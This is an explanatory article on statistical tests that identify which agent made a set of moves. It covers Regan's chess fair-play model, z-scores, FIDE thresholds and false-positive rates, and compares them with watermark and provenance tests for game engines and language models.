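# Chess fair-play tests and watermark tests as ways to verify which agent made a set of moves

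## What does it mean to test where a set of moves came from?

A test of move origin is a statistical method for working out which agent made a recorded series of decisions, usually when the investigator did not see the agent at work. The agent may be a person, a game-playing program or a language model that operates software tools. The record may be the score sheet of a chess game, the betting history of an online poker account, or an action log, which lists a software agent's observations and actions in order. Fair-play tests and watermark tests developed separately. Chess officials use fair-play tests to look for people whose moves match a computer program's more often than their own strength would explain. Developers of language models use watermark tests to look for a faint pattern that they built into a model's output with a secret key.

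When a club player wins an online tournament ahead of several grandmasters, the organiser may suspect that the player used a chess engine, a program that scores the available moves and recommends the best. Engines run on any phone and outplay every human. The organiser has the moves to examine, but suspicion alone is a poor basis for an accusation. Brown (2026), in *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating*, reported that FIDE, the international chess federation, suspended Vladimir Kramnik for at least a year after he made unproven cheating allegations against fellow players. One of them, the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, denied the allegations and died in 2025 at the age of 29. Kramnik plans to appeal the suspension.

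A developer who trains an agent and sells access to it may notice that a rival service behaves oddly like that agent. The developer can run its own agent freely but can only send requests to the rival service and read the answers. *Stemma* (2026), a method for tracing the origin of language models, gives the evaluator the same unequal access. It counts two models as related if they are identical or linked by derivation, for example if one was made by retraining the other. A dispute of this sort arose in chess in 2021, when Tord Romstad and Stéphane Nicolet, leading developers of the free engine Stockfish, sued the software company ChessBase in Munich. The Stockfish team later announced a settlement.

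The organiser needs a test that separates a person from engines in general, and hardly cares which engine it was. The developer has to separate one agent from others that may be equally strong, and strong agents tend to find the same good moves.

### Three kinds of evidence

An investigator can look for resemblance to an engine, for resemblance to a reference copy, or for a planted mark.

An investigator measures how closely a player's moves resemble an engine's by running an engine on the positions the player faced and calculating the match rate, which is the share of the player's moves that are the engine's first choice. This requires nobody's cooperation. But a high match rate proves little by itself, since both beginners and world champions will find an obvious recapture. The investigator also has to estimate how often an honest player of the same strength would have matched the engine,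 and the strength of the evidence depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

A reference copy is a copy of the suspected agent that the investigator can run for comparison. The investigator gives the copy and the suspect the same decision points (situations, as the player sees them, in which the player must choose a move) and compares what they do. Arbitrary habits help identify an agent more than good moves do. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offered language models several tools that did the same job, such as three differently named ways to create a calendar entry, and recorded which one each model picked. The task gave no reason to prefer any of the tools, but the models' preferences differed enough for the test to tell apart all 630 pairs of distinct models in the main experiment.

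A watermark is a deliberate, keyed bias in an agent's choices that a later test can detect. Only someone who controls the agent can add one, and they must do so before the agent makes the moves. In one common design, the key divides the moves at each decision point into a green list, which the agent slightly favours, and a red list of the rest. Anyone with the key can later count the green moves in a record. If the key randomly assigns a quarter of the moves to the green list, a player who knows nothing of the key should choose green moves about a quarter of the time. This expected rate follows from the watermark's design, so nobody needs to model how people play chess to calculate it.

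Kim, Fang and Sandholm (2026), in *Watermarking Game-Playing Agents in Perfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, adapted a language-model watermark to chess engines and proposed using it to catch players who use engines without permission. They also proposed using it to detect engine theft, and argued that a hidden watermark could have given more evidence to the Stockfish developers, whose evidence included leaked source code from the proprietary engine Houdini 6.

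### One coin, 100 tosses

Regan (2025), in *Arbiters Corner April 2025*, used a fair coin to explain his chess test to tournament officials, with heads standing for a move that matches the engine's first choice. In 100 tosses, the expected number of heads is 50. The standard deviation, the typical size of the scatter around that figure, is 5 (the square root of 100 × ½ × ½).

Suppose the coin lands heads 70 times in 100 tosses. The null hypothesis is the innocent explanation being tested, here that the coin is fair. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the observed count exceeds what the null hypothesis predicts, here (70 − 50) / 5 = 4. A fair coin has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of reaching z = 4 or higher. This chance is one-sided, meaning that it covers only a surplus of heads, because a shortage of heads, or of engine moves, would not support the accusation. The odds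 in the table come from the bell curve, which closely approximates the coin at 100 tosses. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) applies the same odds to chess.

| Heads in 100 tosses | z-score | Chance of a result at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 65 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 70 | 4 | 1 in 31,574 |
| 75 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |

An investigator has to choose a threshold, which determines the false-positive rate, or how often the test flags a case when the null hypothesis is true. If someone tossed 10,000 fair coins 100 times each and flagged every coin with at least 60 heads, they would flag more than 200 coins. If they raised the threshold to 70 heads, the most likely number of flagged coins would be zero.

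A strict threshold reduces a test's power, which is how often it flags a case it should flag. With a threshold of z = 4, a test flags a coin that lands heads 60% of the time in only about 2% of 100-toss runs. It flags the same coin in about half of 400-toss runs and about 99% of 1,000-toss runs. The surplus of heads grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root, so even a small bias becomes detectable with enough tosses. The length of the record therefore matters a great deal in every test of this family.

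A clean result is also weak evidence until we know the test's power, or how likely it is to detect a different source. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that resell access to well-known language models, warns that where a test found no measurable difference between a reseller's output and the official model's, the result applied only to the samples tested and did not certify that the reseller was running the real model.

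The chance that a flagged suspect is innocent depends on how many suspects were guilty to begin with, so it is not the same as the false-positive rate. If a bag holds only fair coins, for example, every flagged coin is fair, whatever its z-score.

The null hypothesis differs from test to test. In a chess fair-play test, it is that the player chose the moves unaided, at roughly the strength of their past results. In the watermark test of Kim and colleagues, it is that the player had no knowledge of the green and red lists. The test of Wang and colleagues is for customers who want to know whether a service runs the model it advertises, so its null hypothesis is that the service and the reference copy are the same model. A high score is evidence that the models differ, and a false positive means wrongly accusing an honest provider of swapping models. A developer cannot prove that a rival stole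 a model just by showing that the rival's model passes this test, because almost any model will pass when there is too little data.

### Engine scores and ratings

An engine chooses a move by trying each option and the possible replies, scoring the resulting positions, and keeping the move that comes out best against the strongest reply. Scores are given in centipawns, and 100 centipawns traditionally meant an advantage worth one pawn. The Stockfish developers have since recalibrated their scale so that 100 centipawns means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0 means a nearly certain draw. Elo ratings measure players rather than positions. The gap between two players' ratings predicts their average score per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point. In FIDE's (2023) table, a player rated 200 points higher than their opponent should average 0.76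 points a game, and a player rated 400 points higher should average 0.92. Magnus Carlsen led the human list in December 2026 with a rating of 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026).

Engines are far stronger than the players at the top of that list. Some engine rankings put Stockfish 15.1, a version from 2022, above 4000, but a rating only has meaning within the pool of opponents that produced it. The Stockfish developers explain that to place the program on the human scale, a person would have to play it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins. The current version, Stockfish 19, gained up to 44 points over its predecessor in the Stockfish team's tests. Engine agreement is strong evidence against a person because engines play so much better than people, but that gap doesn't help tell one engine from another. Top engines draw almost all their games from balanced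 openings, and the developers' example of a convincing match victory, 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, corresponds to a gap of only about 60 points on FIDE's table.

### Why a chess player can be predictable and a poker player cannot

The way an agent picks its moves also affects how much a comparison of them can reveal. An agent with a pure strategy always picks the same move in the same situation, while one with a mixed strategy picks among moves at random with fixed probabilities.

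Rock-paper-scissors shows why a player would randomise. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A player who always makes the same throw loses every round to an opponent who has noticed, so the worst-case average is −1. A player who throws each with probability one third averages 0 against any opponent. Schmid (2021) uses this comparison in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* to show how games with hidden information, here the opponent's simultaneous throw, differ from games like chess. When both players randomise evenly, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

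Exploitability is how much more an opponent playing the best response gains against a strategy than against equilibrium play. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. Against a player who throws rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, the best response is to always play paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. If the player throws rock 36% of the time and the others 32% each, the gain shrinks to 0.04. A watermark in such a game also favours certain moves, so Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization*, measure how much it increases exploitability.

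Chess players don't need to randomise. Both see the whole board, and each replies to a move already made, so an opponent gains nothing by having predicted it. In principle, one can find an optimal pure strategy, which involves no random choices, by working backwards from the final positions and choosing the best available result for the side to move at every step. *Does randomization matter in dynamic games?* (2019) proves a stronger result for two-player games with open information in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the players randomise in an equilibrium and still play optimally from every position, then replacing each random choice with any one of the moves it could have produced still gives an equilibrium. Chess is too large for anyone to have computed its optimal strategy, but engines work on the same principle and play the move with the highest score.

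Poker players hold cards that their opponents cannot see. If a player bets heavily only with strong hands, opponents learn to fold to those bets, and if the player also bluffs with every weak hand, they learn to call. Good players therefore bluff only some of the time, and unpredictably. *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (2009) credits Kuhn with showing that the optimal strategy for a simplified poker game is randomised. The solution to such a game is in effect a table of probabilities. The table computed for *StratFormer* (2026) covers 936 decision points in Leduc hold'em, a research game with a six-card deck. Bowling, Burch and colleagues essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em, which people play competitively, in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017).

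Hidden information creates the need to mix, or choose between moves at random, in chess variants as well as card games. In Fog of War chess, each player sees only part of the board. Zhang and Sandholm (2025) observe in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that if a player follows a pure strategy that the opponent knows, the opponent is essentially playing ordinary chess, while the player still sees only part of the board. In one opening position, White gains almost a full pawn on average by usually developing a knight and occasionally bringing out the queen. The need to mix is weaker in some card games because the random deal already hides some of what mixing would hide, and a few small poker endgames have pure strategies that are close to optimal.

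When an agent randomizes its moves, an investigator can't identify it simply by checking whether they match a reference copy's. A perfect copy of an equilibrium rock-paper-scissors player will match the original on about one throw in three, and so will a player who always throws rock.

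## How do chess investigators turn engine agreement into a statistical test?

During Vladimir Kramnik's world championship match against Veselin Topalov in October 2006, Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, accused Kramnik of copying moves from the engine Fritz 9. In a letter reproduced in ChessBase's *Silvio Danailov accuses Kramnik of using Fritz 9* (2006), Danailov claimed that in the second game, 40 of the 46 moves Kramnik played after leaving known opening theory were the engine's first choice, a match rate of 87%.

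Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, ran Fritz 9 on the same games and posted his logs on the University at Buffalo's page *Testing Team Topalov's Claims of Cheating at Chess*. For the second game, he got nearly the same match rate as Danailov, 85%, but 25 of the 46 moves were basically forced, and the matches on the other 21 looked "highly random" to him. For the third game, he got a much lower rate for Kramnik than Danailov had, and Topalov matched the engine more often than Kramnik did. Regan's preliminary conclusion was that the statistics neither established cheating nor ruled it out.

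*Rybka Game 2 done* (Buczyna and Regan, 2006), an email exchange, discusses a second run with a different engine, Rybka, which agreed with 30 of Kramnik's last 32 moves. Regan's collaborator Jason Buczyna thought the rate was unusually high even without the forced moves and the ties, and wanted to compare it with Kramnik's usual endgame play. Regan replied that the size of the engine's preference mattered, since a match is weak evidence when the best move is far better than the next one. He guessed that strong grandmasters would choose the better of two moves about 68% of the time when the gap was 20 to 30 centipawns. By that standard, he found only two matches that were close decisions, along with some ties and two clear mismatches. The disagreement depended on a guess about how often grandmasters find particular moves, which Regan's later work replaced with an estimate from thousands of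 games.

A fixed limit on the match rate would fail for two other reasons. First, stronger players match more often. *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* (Regan, 2013) gives typical rates of 45.8% for players rated 2000 and 57.8% for players rated 2800. Second, the positions a player faces can change the rate by more than that 800-point difference in rating does. A player rated 2700 should match about 62% of the time in the positions that the grandmaster Le Quang Liem faced at one 2012 tournament, but less than 47% of the time in positions from games between engines.

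Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place at Montreal in 1979, but Tal had the highest match rate in the field, 61.6%, and Karpov the lowest, 49.9%. For the positions they faced, Regan's model predicted 56.8% for Tal and 51.0% for Karpov, so Karpov's low rate was close to the prediction.

### From engine scores to move probabilities

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) presents the formula at the core of the test. The formula uses a position and a player's strength to calculate the probability that the player will choose each available move.

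The investigator first has an engine score all the reasonable moves in each position, including those that neither the engine nor the player chose. Regan and Haworth used Rybka 3, then the top program on a leading engine list, set to look 13 half-moves ahead. They left out the first eight moves of each game, which players often know by heart, as well as repeated positions and positions in which one side led by more than three pawns.

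The next step converts each move's loss in value into a scaled loss, written δ. People are less careful with small amounts when one side is already ahead. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, found that players who were about half a pawn ahead made errors almost twice as large, on average, as players in level positions. They thought it implausible that masters play half as well with a small lead, and concluded that people judge a difference in proportion to the overall advantage. The model therefore gives less weight to losses further from equality. If v₀ is the score of the best move in pawns, vⱼ is the score of move j, and both favour the same side, then

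δⱼ = | ln(1 + |v₀|) − ln(1 + |vⱼ|) |

Dropping from a level position to one pawn down gives a scaled loss of 0.69, while dropping from three pawns up to two gives 0.29.

Two parameters then turn the scaled losses into probabilities. Sensitivity, s, describes how well a player notices small differences between moves, and a lower value is better. Consistency, c, describes how reliably the player avoids poor moves, and a higher value is better. The formula has two parts:

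yⱼ = exp(−(δⱼ / s)^c)

pⱼ = p₀^(1/yⱼ)

Here yⱼ measures the appeal of move j, which is 1 for the best move and falls towards 0 as the loss grows. The best move has probability p₀, and every other move's probability is a power of p₀. The investigator finds the one value of p₀ that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a position has three legal moves. The best keeps the game level, the next loses a fifth of a pawn and the last loses a whole pawn. Regan and Haworth's fitted values are s = 0.080 and c = 0.513 for players rated 2700, and s = 0.168 and c = 0.436 for players rated 1600. They give these predictions:

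| Engine score after the move | Scaled loss | Chance that a 2700 player chooses it | Chance that a 1600 player chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0 | 74% | 65% |
| −0.20 | 0.18 | 25% | 29% |
| −1.00 | 0.69 | 0.2% | 6% |

For the 2700 player, the second move has y = 0.217, so its probability is p₀ to the power of 4.6. With p₀ = 0.743, that comes to 0.255.

Regan and Haworth got better results with powers than with the simpler approach of making each probability proportional to y. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, reports that the simpler kind of model badly underestimates how often people play the second-best and third-best moves, while the version with powers does so only slightly.

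Regan and Haworth estimated s and c for each rating level from games between players with nearly equal ratings, using 5,000 to 25,000 positions per level. They chose the values that best reproduced how often those players had chosen the best move, the second-best move and so on. At 2700, the fitted model predicted a match rate of 56.2%, and the real rate was 56.3%. At 1600, it predicted 44.0%, and the real rate was 42.9%.

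To test a player, an investigator starts from the s and c for that player's rating. The current model works the same way but uses more data and a third parameter. *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024) describes training it on in-person games from 2010 to 2019 by players rated from 1025 to 2825. The third parameter helps account for moves whose value changes as the engine searches deeper, since a person may fall for a move that looks good only at first. The model uses the engine's scores but no other information about chess, such as where the pieces stand.

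### The z-score

Write rᵢ for the predicted chance of a match in position i, which is the value of p₀ there. Each position is then like a coin with its own bias. Count a match as 1 and a miss as 0. The average result is rᵢ. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)² + (1 − rᵢ)rᵢ² = rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)

If the positions are independent, both the averages and the variances add up over the whole record. The standard deviation is the square root of the total variance, so

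z = (number of matches − Σrᵢ) / √(Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ))

With 100 positions and r = ½ in all of them, this is the calculation for 100 tosses of a fair coin.

Suppose that a player matches the engine on 165 of 250 moves, or 66%. In 50 of the positions the best move is nearly forced, so the probability of a match is r = 0.98. In the other 200, r = 0.45. The expected number of matches is 50 × 0.98 + 200 × 0.45 = 139. The variance is 50 × 0.0196 + 200 × 0.2475 = 50.5, so the standard deviation is 7.1, and the player's total is 3.7 standard deviations above the expected number. An investigator who overlooked the forced moves and assumed r = 0.45 throughout would expect only 112.5 matches and would put the player 6.7 standard deviations above that.

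| | With the forced moves | Assuming r = 0.45 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Expected matches | 139 | 112.5 |
| Surplus | 26 | 52.5 |
| Standard deviation | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| z-score | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| Chance of a result at least this high | about 1 in 8,000 | about 1 in 80 billion |

The forced positions add 49 expected matches and almost no variance, so nearly all the evidence comes from the 200 open decisions. The result also depends on the estimate of the player's strength. If the correct match probability for those 200 positions were 0.50 instead of 0.45, the expected total would rise to 149 matches and z would drop to 2.2.

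A player's moves aren't independent, because several may belong to one plan, and a player who has misjudged a position may go on misjudging it. This makes the number of matches vary more than the formula predicts. Regan and Biswas, in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, suggest multiplying the standard deviation by 1.15 to allow for this and for errors in the model. In the example, that reduces z from 3.7 to 3.2 and changes the odds to about 1 in 1,400. In a later talk, Regan put the reduction in z at 10% to 15%. He calibrated it with millions of trials on artificial players he calls Frankenstein players, and checked that their scores followed the bell curve at every rating level.

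### Measuring lost value and performance

A match count treats every miss alike, whether the player chose a move that was almost as good or threw away a rook. Regan's model therefore supports a parallel test on how much value the player lost. At each position, the expected loss is the sum of each move's probability multiplied by its scaled loss:

eᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼδⱼ

The variance at each position is the average squared loss minus the square of the average loss, or Σⱼ pⱼδⱼ² − eᵢ². The investigator adds up the expected losses and the variances over all the positions, subtracts the player's actual total loss from the expected total, and divides the difference by the standard deviation. A positive z-score means the player lost less than expected. Regan and Biswas multiply the standard deviation by 1.4 for this test, a larger adjustment than they make for the match count.

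In the position with three moves, the expected loss is 0.048 for the 2700 player and 0.096 for the 1600 player. The stronger player is only about 10 percentage points more likely to match the engine but is expected to lose half as much value, mainly because the weaker player sometimes loses a whole pawn. Someone who uses an engine only to avoid blunders could therefore stand out more on lost value than on matches.

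Another test, the equal-top test, counts a player's move as a match if it is any of the moves the engine rates as equal best. Regan says that 8% to 10% of positions have more than one best move. The engine must still list one of them first, so a simple count records a miss when a player chooses another, even though it is equally good.

The model can also run in reverse. Instead of starting with a rating and predicting the moves, the investigator starts with the moves and works out which s and c fit them best. The result is an Intrinsic Performance Rating, which puts the quality of the moves on the Elo scale without using the results of the games. Comparing players directly by their average loss would be unfair, because some of them faced easier positions. Regan and colleagues therefore calculate the loss that a player with the fitted s and c would be expected to have on one fixed set of positions,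 and convert it with a straight line:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × expected loss per move

An expected loss of 0.0572 gives a rating of 2689, and 0.0883 gives 2210. A player who never lost any value would get 3571. These constants apply only to Rybka 3 at the depth used, and another engine needs its own calibration.

This formula gives José Raoul Capablanca's games at New York in 1927 a rating of 2936, higher than any human player's rating today, although no chess engine existed at the time. A performance rating can be this high by chance, and the margins of error are wide even over a long tournament. Regan's figures for Montreal 1979, from a newer engine, are 2625 ± 155 for Karpov and 2730 ± 185 for Tal, although Karpov's official rating was 90 points higher. The rating is easier for an official to picture than a z-score, but only the z-score measures how surprising the play would be from that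 particular player.

### Screening before the full test

The full test takes hours of computing per game, which is too slow to run on everyone in a large tournament. Regan's screening test produces figures for all players within about an hour of the games finishing. It compares each player's match rate and scaled loss with the averages for other players of the same rating, and combines the two comparisons into a single score, the Raw Outlier Index.

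The University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 4A*, a set of course notes, explains the combination. Match rate and lost value overlap as evidence, so adding their z-scores as if they were separate would exaggerate the result. If ρ is the correlation between them, the combined score is

z = (z₁ + z₂) / √(2 + 2ρ)

The index is then 50 + 5z, which gives it the same average (50) and standard deviation (5) as the 100 coin tosses. Regan calls a score of 65 an amber alert, 70 a code orange and 75 a red. 4NCL's *Article on Fair Play*, a guide from a British team league, treats scores from 40 to 60 as normal. It advises taking a complaint seriously for scores from 60 to 70, and suggests contacting FIDE's fair-play officials at 70 or above.

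Screening also protects players from selective complaints. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (2025), Regan points out that an engine's top-ranked move changes as it searches, especially at the start. An opponent watching the engine may count a match if it ranks the player's move first at any moment, and may also pick out the most suspicious-looking stretch of the game. The screening program instead runs the engine for a fixed amount of work on every position and normally counts every move from the 9th to the 60th.

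The index does not separate easy positions from difficult ones. Suppose the player with 165 matches had faced 80 nearly forced positions instead of 50. The screening test would still assume the usual mix. If the expected count for that mix were 139 matches, with a standard deviation of 7.1, the match rate alone would give a score of about 68, an amber alert. In the full test, the expected count for these positions would be 155 matches, and the z-score would be only 1.5. Regan reports that the full test most often traces a high screening score to the positions themselves. He considers only the full test suitable for judging a player.

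Honest players can also get a very high index. Players enter FIDE's prize-giving events nearly 100,000 times a year, and about 1 honest result in 30,000 should reach an index of 70, so officials should expect around three such results a year by chance. In 2023, Regan's screening gave an index of 75 to a player rated in the 1400s who had won only 4 points from 9 games.

### What FIDE does with a z-score

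FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), which took effect on 18 November 2024, allow statistics alone to create a presumption of cheating. Regan's method is the only one FIDE has approved. It combines the z-scores for matching, equal-top moves and scaled loss into one figure. If that figure is above the threshold and FIDE's Fair Play Commission opens disciplinary proceedings, the player has to rebut the presumption.

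The threshold is 5.00 for in-person games, which fewer than 1 in 3 million honest performances should reach. For online games it is 4.25, which about 1 in 100,000 should reach. FIDE sets the online threshold lower because cheating is more common online, so a given score is more likely to come from cheating. It aims for final odds of about 1,000 to 1 against fair play. FIDE considers this near the strict end of "comfortable satisfaction", the standard of proof that the Court of Arbitration for Sport uses.

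These thresholds apply when there is no other evidence, but a z-score of 2.50 or more can support other evidence if it exists. FIDE's *AC Regulations 2022* (2022) already contained the thresholds of 5.00 and 2.50.

A score of 2.50 is weak evidence by itself, since about 1 in 161 honest performances should reach it. Regan explains the lower threshold with the example of a player caught with a phone. Very few honest players carry a phone during a game, so it is unlikely that any of them would also get a high score by luck. The extra evidence has to be relevant to cheating, though. Regan contrasts the phone with green sneakers, which are also rare but have nothing to do with cheating. Investigators who could choose any odd feature after seeing the score would find one for almost anybody.

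The score in the 250-move example would fall below both thresholds for a finding based on statistics alone, with or without the adjustment for dependent moves, but it could support other evidence. The investigator who forgot to account for the forced moves would get a score above both thresholds.

A high score leads to an investigation before any punishment. A panel of up to three commission members considers physical evidence and observations along with the statistics, and may ask grandmasters for their opinion of the moves. The accused player has the right to respond in writing unless the panel unanimously dismisses the case. The commission then votes on whether to send the case to FIDE's Ethics and Disciplinary Commission for judgment. In online cases, officials can treat video evidence or expert opinion as grounds for suspicion even when the statistics are insufficient.

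FIDE's regulations also cover accusers. FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on an unsupported assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating, and it can punish people who make reckless accusations in public or in private. In Kramnik's case, according to ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission issues a decision* (2026), the commission banned him for two years, with the second year suspended on probation, and ordered 12 months of unpaid service to the chess community.

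FIDE has authority over its own official online competitions, but most online games take place on commercial or volunteer-run servers such as Chess.com and Lichess. Regan noted in 2013 that online servers used specialised tests that drew on more than the record of moves, including the exact time spent on each move and the profiles of particular engines. Platforms can also record clicks and window switches. If a player scored 3.5 on move quality and 3.5 on such behavioural data, and the two scores were independent, the combined score would be 4.95, well above FIDE's online threshold. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.5, the combined score would be 4.04, below the threshold.

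An outsider who has the moves can check a claim about match rates by running an engine, as Regan did in 2006, but can check a claim about clicks or window changes only if the platform releases its records.

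## How often is the chess test wrong, and what does it miss?

Suppose an organiser screens a million players, nearly all of them honest, and flags everyone with a z-score of 4 or higher. An honest player has a 1 in 31,574 chance of scoring that high by luck, so the organiser will flag about 32 honest players. If 1 in 1,000 players cheats and the test catches half of the cheaters, the organiser also flags 500 cheaters, and about 94% of the flags are right. If only 1 in 100,000 cheats, the organiser catches 5 of the 10 cheaters and still flags about 32 honest players, so only about 14% of the flags are right.

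In general, if π is the share of players who cheat, P is the power of the test and α is its false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = πP / (πP + (1 − π)α)

The table compares thresholds of 4 and 5. It is based on the assumption that the cheats' z-scores follow a bell curve centred on 4, with a standard deviation of 1, so half of the cheats reach 4 but only about 16% reach 5.

| Share of players who cheat | Flags that are right at z = 4 | Flags that are right at z = 5 |
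|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 99.7% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 14% | 85% |

Nobody knows the true rate of cheating. Regan guesses it is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 for in-person chess, and between 1 in 50 and 1 in 100 online. At those rates, a score of 4 is strong evidence of cheating online, but in person it makes cheating only slightly more likely than not.

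Regan's shortcut leaves out the test's power, which is the share of cheats it catches. He divides the odds of about 30,000 to 1 for a score of 4 by 100 for online play, which gives 300 to 1 against fair play. He argues that a less sensitive test would give the same final odds because it would also be less likely to flag a brilliant honest performance. This holds only if honest scores reach 4 less often than the bell curve predicts. If they follow the curve, the organiser flags 32 of every million honest players however few cheats the test catches, and a test that catches a tenth of the cheats gives a tenth of Regan's final odds.

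Outdated ratings add to the false flags. Young players can improve much faster than their ratings rise, and during the pandemic their official ratings stood still. Regan says estimating their true growth was his main scientific role in that period. In the earlier 250-move example, suppose an honest player matches the engine on 50% of the open decisions on average, when 45% would be expected from their rating. That player has about a 1 in 200 chance of reaching z = 4.

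### Searching many players and events

In an open tournament with 500 honest players, the chance that at least one reaches z = 4 is about 1 in 63. If the organiser tests everyone and then accuses the player with the highest score, 1 in 63 is the relevant figure, and the single-player figure of 1 in 31,574 greatly overstates the evidence. Statisticians call this the look-elsewhere effect. Regan asks how many other people the investigator could have tested, in the same tournament and in comparable events that weekend, month or year.

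*Littlewood's Law* (2013), a blog post on chess cheating, shows that a person who notices about 1.62 million distinct events in a month has a better than 80% chance of seeing at least one million-to-one event among them. Regan told ChessBase (2022) that people play about a million games a day online, so a one-in-a-million game should turn up daily.

Winning streaks cause the same problem, because someone who searches a player's whole history for the best run will find one that looks extraordinary. A player who wins 85% of their games and loses the rest has about a 1 in 190 chance of winning at least 45 out of 46 games. But 46,000 games contain 1,000 separate runs of 46, and about five of them should be that good.

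In November 2023, Vladimir Kramnik publicly questioned the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura's score of 45.5 out of 46 in online blitz games. Chess.com's fair-play team found no cheating. FIDE's Fair Play Commission later asked several experts to review Kramnik's claims, and FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) summarises their findings. The economist and grandmaster David Smerdon applied Kramnik's parameters to the 50 leading blitz players on Chess.com and concluded that their streaks were consistent with normal variation. Regan found no evidence of cheating in the games he examined by Nakamura and Daniel Naroditsky.

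Kramnik replied that the experts had misrepresented his method and that the "overperforming streaks" he studies are different from winning streaks. The ethics chamber accepted that the review could not definitively prove the method unreliable, because Kramnik had not fully disclosed it. It still ruled that an unvalidated method was not an adequate basis for publicly linking named players with cheating.

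### Perfect games from before computers

Games in which engine help was impossible or very unlikely can show how often engine agreement misleads. In *On the limits of engine analysis for cheating detection in chess*, Barnes and Hernandez-Castro (2015) searched such games for ones that an investigator could easily mistake for cheating. *Automatic detection of cheating* (2015), a chess blogger's summary of their work, puts the sample at 70,000 games from before 1950 and 50,000 from 1950 to 2005. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro ran a shallow engine search on all of them, then narrowed the set to 250 by analysing the most suspicious games more deeply.

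One of the blogger's examples is a game that Max Weiss won in New York in 1889. After the opening, Weiss played 26 consecutive moves that the analysis rated as perfect. A player rated 2800 typically matches the engine on 57.8% of moves. If Weiss had that chance in every position, the odds against such a run would be about 1.5 million to 1. If many of the moves were easy and his average chance was 75%, the odds would be about 1,800 to 1. A search of 120,000 games covers 240,000 records, one for each player in each game, so runs with odds of 1,800 to 1 should be fairly common.

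Barnes and Hernandez-Castro concluded that there was a serious risk of many false positives, and that it is generally unsafe to treat the moves of a single game as prima facie evidence of cheating. Their work doesn't provide a false-positive rate for Regan's full test, which uses many games and allows for forced moves. They also deliberately chose their final 250 games from a huge collection for being the most engine-like.

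They also found that a game has no single match rate. It changes with the depth of the engine's search, and can change between identical runs if the engine divides its work among several processor threads. An investigator who tries several engines and depths and reports the highest match rate is again selecting the highest of several results, even with only one player and one game.

### One engine move per game

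A cheat who knows how fair-play tests work can ask for help less often. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured how much a player would gain from such limited help. Stockfish played both sides at a rating of 1500, and a full-strength version could replace a limited number of White's moves. Without help, White averaged 0.515 points a game.

Replacing moves at random barely helped, because most of White's own moves lost little expected score. Keren then tried choosing when to replace a move. Under a simple rule, the program replaces White's move if the expected score after the best move exceeds the expected score after the moves White would typically play by more than a fixed limit. For a single replacement, the best limit was about 0.2 points. Under a more elaborate rule, the program also predicts how much White could gain by saving the replacement for later, and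 makes it now only if that looks at least as good.

| Engine moves allowed per game | Random timing | Fixed limit | Comparing with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | |

Each figure is White's average score over a million games. Five engine moves at random points in the game raised the average to 0.585, less than a single well-timed engine move did. On FIDE's rating table, an average of 0.705 corresponds to a rating advantage of about 150 points.

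People would probably gain less from help than Stockfish does. Keren found that human players rated about 1500 on Lichess waste good positions more often than Stockfish does at that setting. From positions worth 0.75 at move 30, Stockfish averaged 0.81 and the human players averaged 0.64. He therefore subtracts 0.08 from his results, which leaves about 0.63 for one well-timed move. He didn't test grandmaster strength, where a helper would have fewer large mistakes to correct.

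Keren also didn't run a fair-play test on these games, but the 250-move example allows a rough estimate of the result. A player might take nine games to make 250 moves that count. Suppose they get one engine move per game, each in a position where they had a 20% chance of finding it alone. The help adds an average of 0.8 matches per game, or 7.2 over nine games. The standard deviation is 7.1, so the player's z-score averages about 1 instead of 0. The chance of reaching a z-score of 4 is then about 1 in 740, and the chance of reaching 5, FIDE's in-person threshold, is about 1 in 30,000. The average would reach 5 only after the player had cheated in about 225 games.

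The test of lost value should respond more strongly, but it would still have to distinguish one prevented mistake per game from the ordinary variation in the player's other moves.

### Where the good moves fall

Regan's formula compares the total number of matches with the expected total, so it ignores which positions produced the matches. Suppose two players face the same four positions, two easy ones with a 90% chance of a match each and two hard ones with a 20% chance each. The expected total is 2.2 matches. One player matches only in the two easy positions, and the other only in the two hard ones. Both have two matches and a z-score of −0.28, but according to the model the first pattern is about 1,300 times as likely as the second.

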